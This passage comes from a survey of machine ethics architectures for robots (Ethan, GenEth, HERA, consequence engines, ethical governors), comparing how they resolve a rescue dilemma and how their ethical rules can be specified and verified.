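Ethan compares the principles that each option violates. The four principles that Dennis and Fisher used in 2024 for the emergency landing rank harm to people first. An Ethan principle covers harm the agent allows as well as harm it causes, so under these four, every option in the hole example violates "do not harm people". The robot's own safety then breaks the tie, so Ethan chooses "ahead left" or "stand still" and the person falls, even though the policy ranks people above the robot.

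To get the rescue, the designers have to split the principle about people in two:

| Option | Do not let people die (3) | Do not bump into people (2) | Do not damage yourself (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | × | | |
| Ahead | × | | × |
| Stand still | × | | |
| Ahead right | | × | × |

Ethan now chooses "ahead right", the only option without a violation at rank 3, although it violates more principles than standing still. This assumes that the designers foresaw the need to distinguish a fatal fall from a bump and that the planner can do so.

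The principle of double effect needs more assumptions. HERA's version requires a positive total, but the scores in the hole example measure only harm. If the designers treat them as negative utilities, every total is below zero and the principle forbids everything. They have to add a value above 14 for the person's survival to outweigh the collision and the loss of the robot. With a value of 20, the total is 20 − 4 − 10 = 6.

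They also have to list the person's survival as the intended consequence and describe what makes the person stop. There are two candidates:

```
person_stops := collision
person_stops := path_blocked
```

With the first mechanism, the person would walk on if there were no collision, so the collision is a bad means to a good end and the principle forbids the rescue. With the second, the person stops because the robot is in the way, so the collision is a side effect and the rescue is the only permissible option.

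The smart home that would not evacuate had a similar problem, but the proposed repair only changed how the lights were described. Here the two mechanisms make different predictions, which an experiment could test. Someone looking at a phone fits the first mechanism, and someone who sees the robot but brakes a moment too late fits the second. It is still odd that a robot may save only the attentive person.

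An agent with Robin Hood's six principles could choose according to its own desires. If its moral rules condemn any harm to a person, all four options fail the first five principles. The sixth permits any possible action that the agent desires, so a robot that wanted to reach a place on its left would go left. GenEth's decision isn't fixed, because its principle depends on the cases that ethicists have judged.

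All these designers could agree that a person matters more than a robot, but whether the robot acts accordingly depends on the size of a weight, the wording of a principle or the description of a cause.

### The systems side by side

The decision rule is only one difference between the systems. In the table, "none" under verification means that the developers reported no formal proof.

| System | Source of options | Prediction of outcomes | Form of the rules | Resolution of conflicts | BDI | Robot test | Verification |
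|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor (2009) | Controller | Fixed damage radii | Prohibitions and obligations | Any prohibition blocks the action | No | Simulation only | None |
| Ethan (2013) | Stored plans, then a planner | Planner's annotations | Ranked principles for each context | Highest rank at which plans differ | Yes | Simulated aircraft | AJPF |
| GenEth (2014) and the eldercare robot (2018) | Fixed list | Scores for each duty | Clauses learned from cases | Ethicists' verdicts | No | Nao | None; comparison with ethicists |
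| Consequence engine (2014) | Grid of positions | Simulation | If-then rule, run as a weighted sum | Weights that favour humans | No | e-pucks | None |
| Declarative engine (2015) | Squares on a grid | Simulation | Severities and a priority list | Strict priority order | Partly (beliefs added for the proof) | Simulation only | AJPF and PRISM |
| Ethical Layer (2016) | Fixed procedure | Simulation | Safety scores based on distance | Threshold for human safety | No | Nao | None |
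| Judgment process of Cointe and colleagues (2016) | Listed acts | Listed consequences | Values, moral rules and ethical principles | Ranked ethical principles | Partly (beliefs and desires) | None | None |
| BDI robot of Bremner and colleagues (2019) | Controller, then a planner | Simulation | Ordered comparisons with thresholds | Strict priority order | Yes | Nao | AJPF, decision module only |
| Juno with HERA (2021) | Listed actions | Causal mechanisms | A choice of ethical theories | Depends on the theory | Yes | Simulated smart home | AJPF |
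| Jason governors (2022) | One from each reasoner | Each reasoner's own rules | Utilities, or "yes", "no" and "maybe" | Arbiter's weights or ranks | Yes | Simulation only | None |

Only the 2019 robot combines a BDI agent, a physical test and a formal proof. Where a robot's options come from matters as much as its rule, because even a robot that puts humans first will let the person fall if "ahead right" is not among those options.

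### Six practical challenges

In 2018, Dennis and Fisher argued that ethical machines would be hard to build even if philosophers settled their disagreements. They surveyed Arkin's governors, GenEth, the consequence engines and Ethan, and drew out six practical challenges:

- *Several objectives.* An ethical reasoner has to limit the robot's ordinary goals and sometimes choose between ethical features, such as safety and privacy. Dennis and Fisher expect most everyday decisions to involve at most one such feature, and many, like answering the front door, to involve none.
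- *Different kinds of evidence.* No single method can assess every feature, and it isn't clear what counts as one. The Andersons' robot has "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, alongside the far more abstract "good". Ethan separates collisions with people from collisions with aircraft, although both concern safety.
- *Real time.* A robot preventing an accident has a fraction of a second to decide. The mediator for patients and caregivers has longer, and a program that advises a committee could take minutes.
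- *Proactivity.* The system may have to suggest actions of its own. It may also have to find out what people want, and how strongly, before it decides whether to intervene.
- *Scrutability.* People tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation. They are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. An explanation can come from design documents, from the robot itself or from a reconstruction after something goes wrong.
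- *Verifiability.* Even simple case studies produce complicated rules. The eldercare robot's principle divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Programmers can implement such rules wrongly, or correctly implement rules that don't reflect people's values.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers cannot simply apply an existing reasoning technique to their preferred ethical theory. One could object that an autopilot also has competing goals, short deadlines and a need for proof. Dennis and Fisher themselves think much of their analysis applies to manners, and their proposed architecture includes a "politeness reasoner".

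The objection is fair for each challenge on its own, but their case depends on how the challenges interact, because measures that help with one can make another harder. For example, having more options improves the chance of finding a rescue but makes simulation slower and model-checking harder.

### Specifying ethics apart from the program

A specification states what a program must achieve, but not how. A specification for a sorting program could require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Ethics has no equally obvious requirement. "Always do the right thing" is too vague to check, and people disagree about what is right.

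Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics* uses the trolley problem as its example of a dilemma. In it, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Small changes to the story alter people's judgements, and many versions have no agreed answer.

A program can still need verification after the people affected have ranked their own values and approved it. Some would call such a program correct by construction, but Dennis and Fisher give the counterexample of a smart home that would not evacuate. Juno's developers could not agree on how to fix this.

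Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property to check. Implementation properties establish that the program follows its ethical theory, often by showing that it always picks the option the theory ranks as least bad. Scenario properties test whether the developers chose the right rules, using situations in which the correct action is known. They compare this to the engineering distinction between verification (building the system correctly) and validation (building the correct system).

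Their examples are an implementation property checked for the 2019 robot and scenario properties checked for Ethan's emergency landing and Juno's smart home. They point out that the proof about the robot does not show whether the robot's preferences match the values of the people concerned.

The hole example shows why one kind is not enough. Consider these two properties:

- *Implementation:* If the robot selects an option that violates a principle, every other option violates a principle at least as serious.
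- *Scenario:* If exactly one option keeps the person out of the hole, the robot selects it.

When Ethan uses the four principles from the emergency landing, it satisfies the implementation property because every option violates "do not harm people", but it fails the scenario property because it lets the person fall. The scenario property contains no ranks, weights or intentions, so it specifies the ethics separately from the program, and developers can use it to test any of the systems.

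Scenario properties work only where people agree on the answer, so they don't settle real dilemmas, but some weaker requirements apply even to those. For instance, a robot should never choose "ahead", because standing still is better for the robot and no worse for the person. People can accept this requirement without deciding what a robot is worth, yet the veto on injuries that the robot causes does not meet it.

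It is also hard to know how many scenarios are enough. Nallur notes that checking whether a robot's ethical sense is correct takes expensive, careful experiments. The Andersons advocate what *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* calls an ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The test gives developers an answer to check against, but it relies on the ethicist being right. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) listed how to specify ethical reasoning, and the properties for verifying it, as open questions. Dennis and Fisher present their two categories only as first steps.

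### When the prediction is wrong

Every proof in this field takes the program's beliefs as given, so a verified choice may rest on a false prediction. Suppose the person has noticed the hole and is about to turn round, but the human-first robot predicts that they will fall in. It drives into them, hurting them slightly and destroying itself unnecessarily, even though the proof of its decision rule is still valid.

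Let *p* be the probability that the person falls if the robot does nothing. If the collision is certain once the robot sets off, the person's expected harm is 4 with the collision and 10*p* without it. The collision is better for the person only if *p* is greater than 0.4. None of the human-first rules includes this probability. They treat the predicted outcome as certain, so the robot would cause the collision even if the chance of a fall were one in ten.

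Winfield and colleagues reduce such errors by having the robot make a new prediction every half second. This works only while the robot can still turn away from a destructive collision.

Defenders of verification can also reply that a proof is meant to cover only the choice. Experiments and sensor tests can check the predictions, and a runtime monitor can report when the proof's assumptions fail. This division helps after an accident, because investigators can concentrate on what the proof left out.

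Another reply is that people also act on false beliefs, and others blame them less when the mistake was reasonable. But we expect people to take more care before they do something drastic, and none of the properties proved so far requires this of a robot. Designers could require the robot, for example, to shout a warning first or to wait until four predictions in a row agree. At two predictions per second, waiting would delay the rescue by a second and a half, which may be too long.

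The objection limits what the proofs establish, but they still have some use, because a robot that predicted perfectly and chose by an equal-weight sum would still let the person fall.

### Who chooses the ranking

Someone also has to decide that the person takes priority over the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield say that how to choose ethical rules is largely unsolved, with no consensus even in simple scenarios. A critic could say that a formal proof gives undeserved authority to the opinions of a few engineers.

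Designers still make an ethical choice when they leave out ethical rules. A robot without such rules continues on its errand and lets the person fall, so its designers have in effect put the errand first. The equal-weight sum also contains a value judgement, because it treats ten points of damage to a robot as worse than six points of harm to a person. An explicit ranking lets other people see the judgement and dispute it, but it doesn't settle who should write the rules.

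Winfield and colleagues wanted roboticists and ethicists to design and validate ethical robots together. Arkin's group also consulted the public. For *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), Chen, Surendran and colleagues asked ordinary adults for their own ethical choices and asked experts to apply formal ethical frameworks. The scenarios were sorting pills with an older adult and playing a game with a child. When both the adult and the child performed poorly, the public and the experts applying most of the frameworks were cautious about deception in the riskier pill task. This agreement gives designers a reasonable starting point, but a survey only shows what people think, and the patient who takes the pills may disagree with the majority.

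Another approach lets the ranking vary. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) proposes ethical governors tailored to each place where a robot works. Its architecture is inspired by virtue ethics, and ethicists evaluated the robot's behaviour in simulations. Tuning can fit a robot to local values, but it also lets users and attackers choose harmful ones. For example, Vanderelst and Winfield made a helpful robot aggressive by changing one line of code.

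Scenario properties could limit this risk. A manufacturer might let owners decide how closely a robot follows them or when it reports a problem, but reject any setting that would let someone fall into the hole when the robot could have stopped them. Someone would still have to choose these fixed requirements, but there would be fewer of them, and they would cover cases on which most people agree. A regulator could set them in public without ranking every value for every home.
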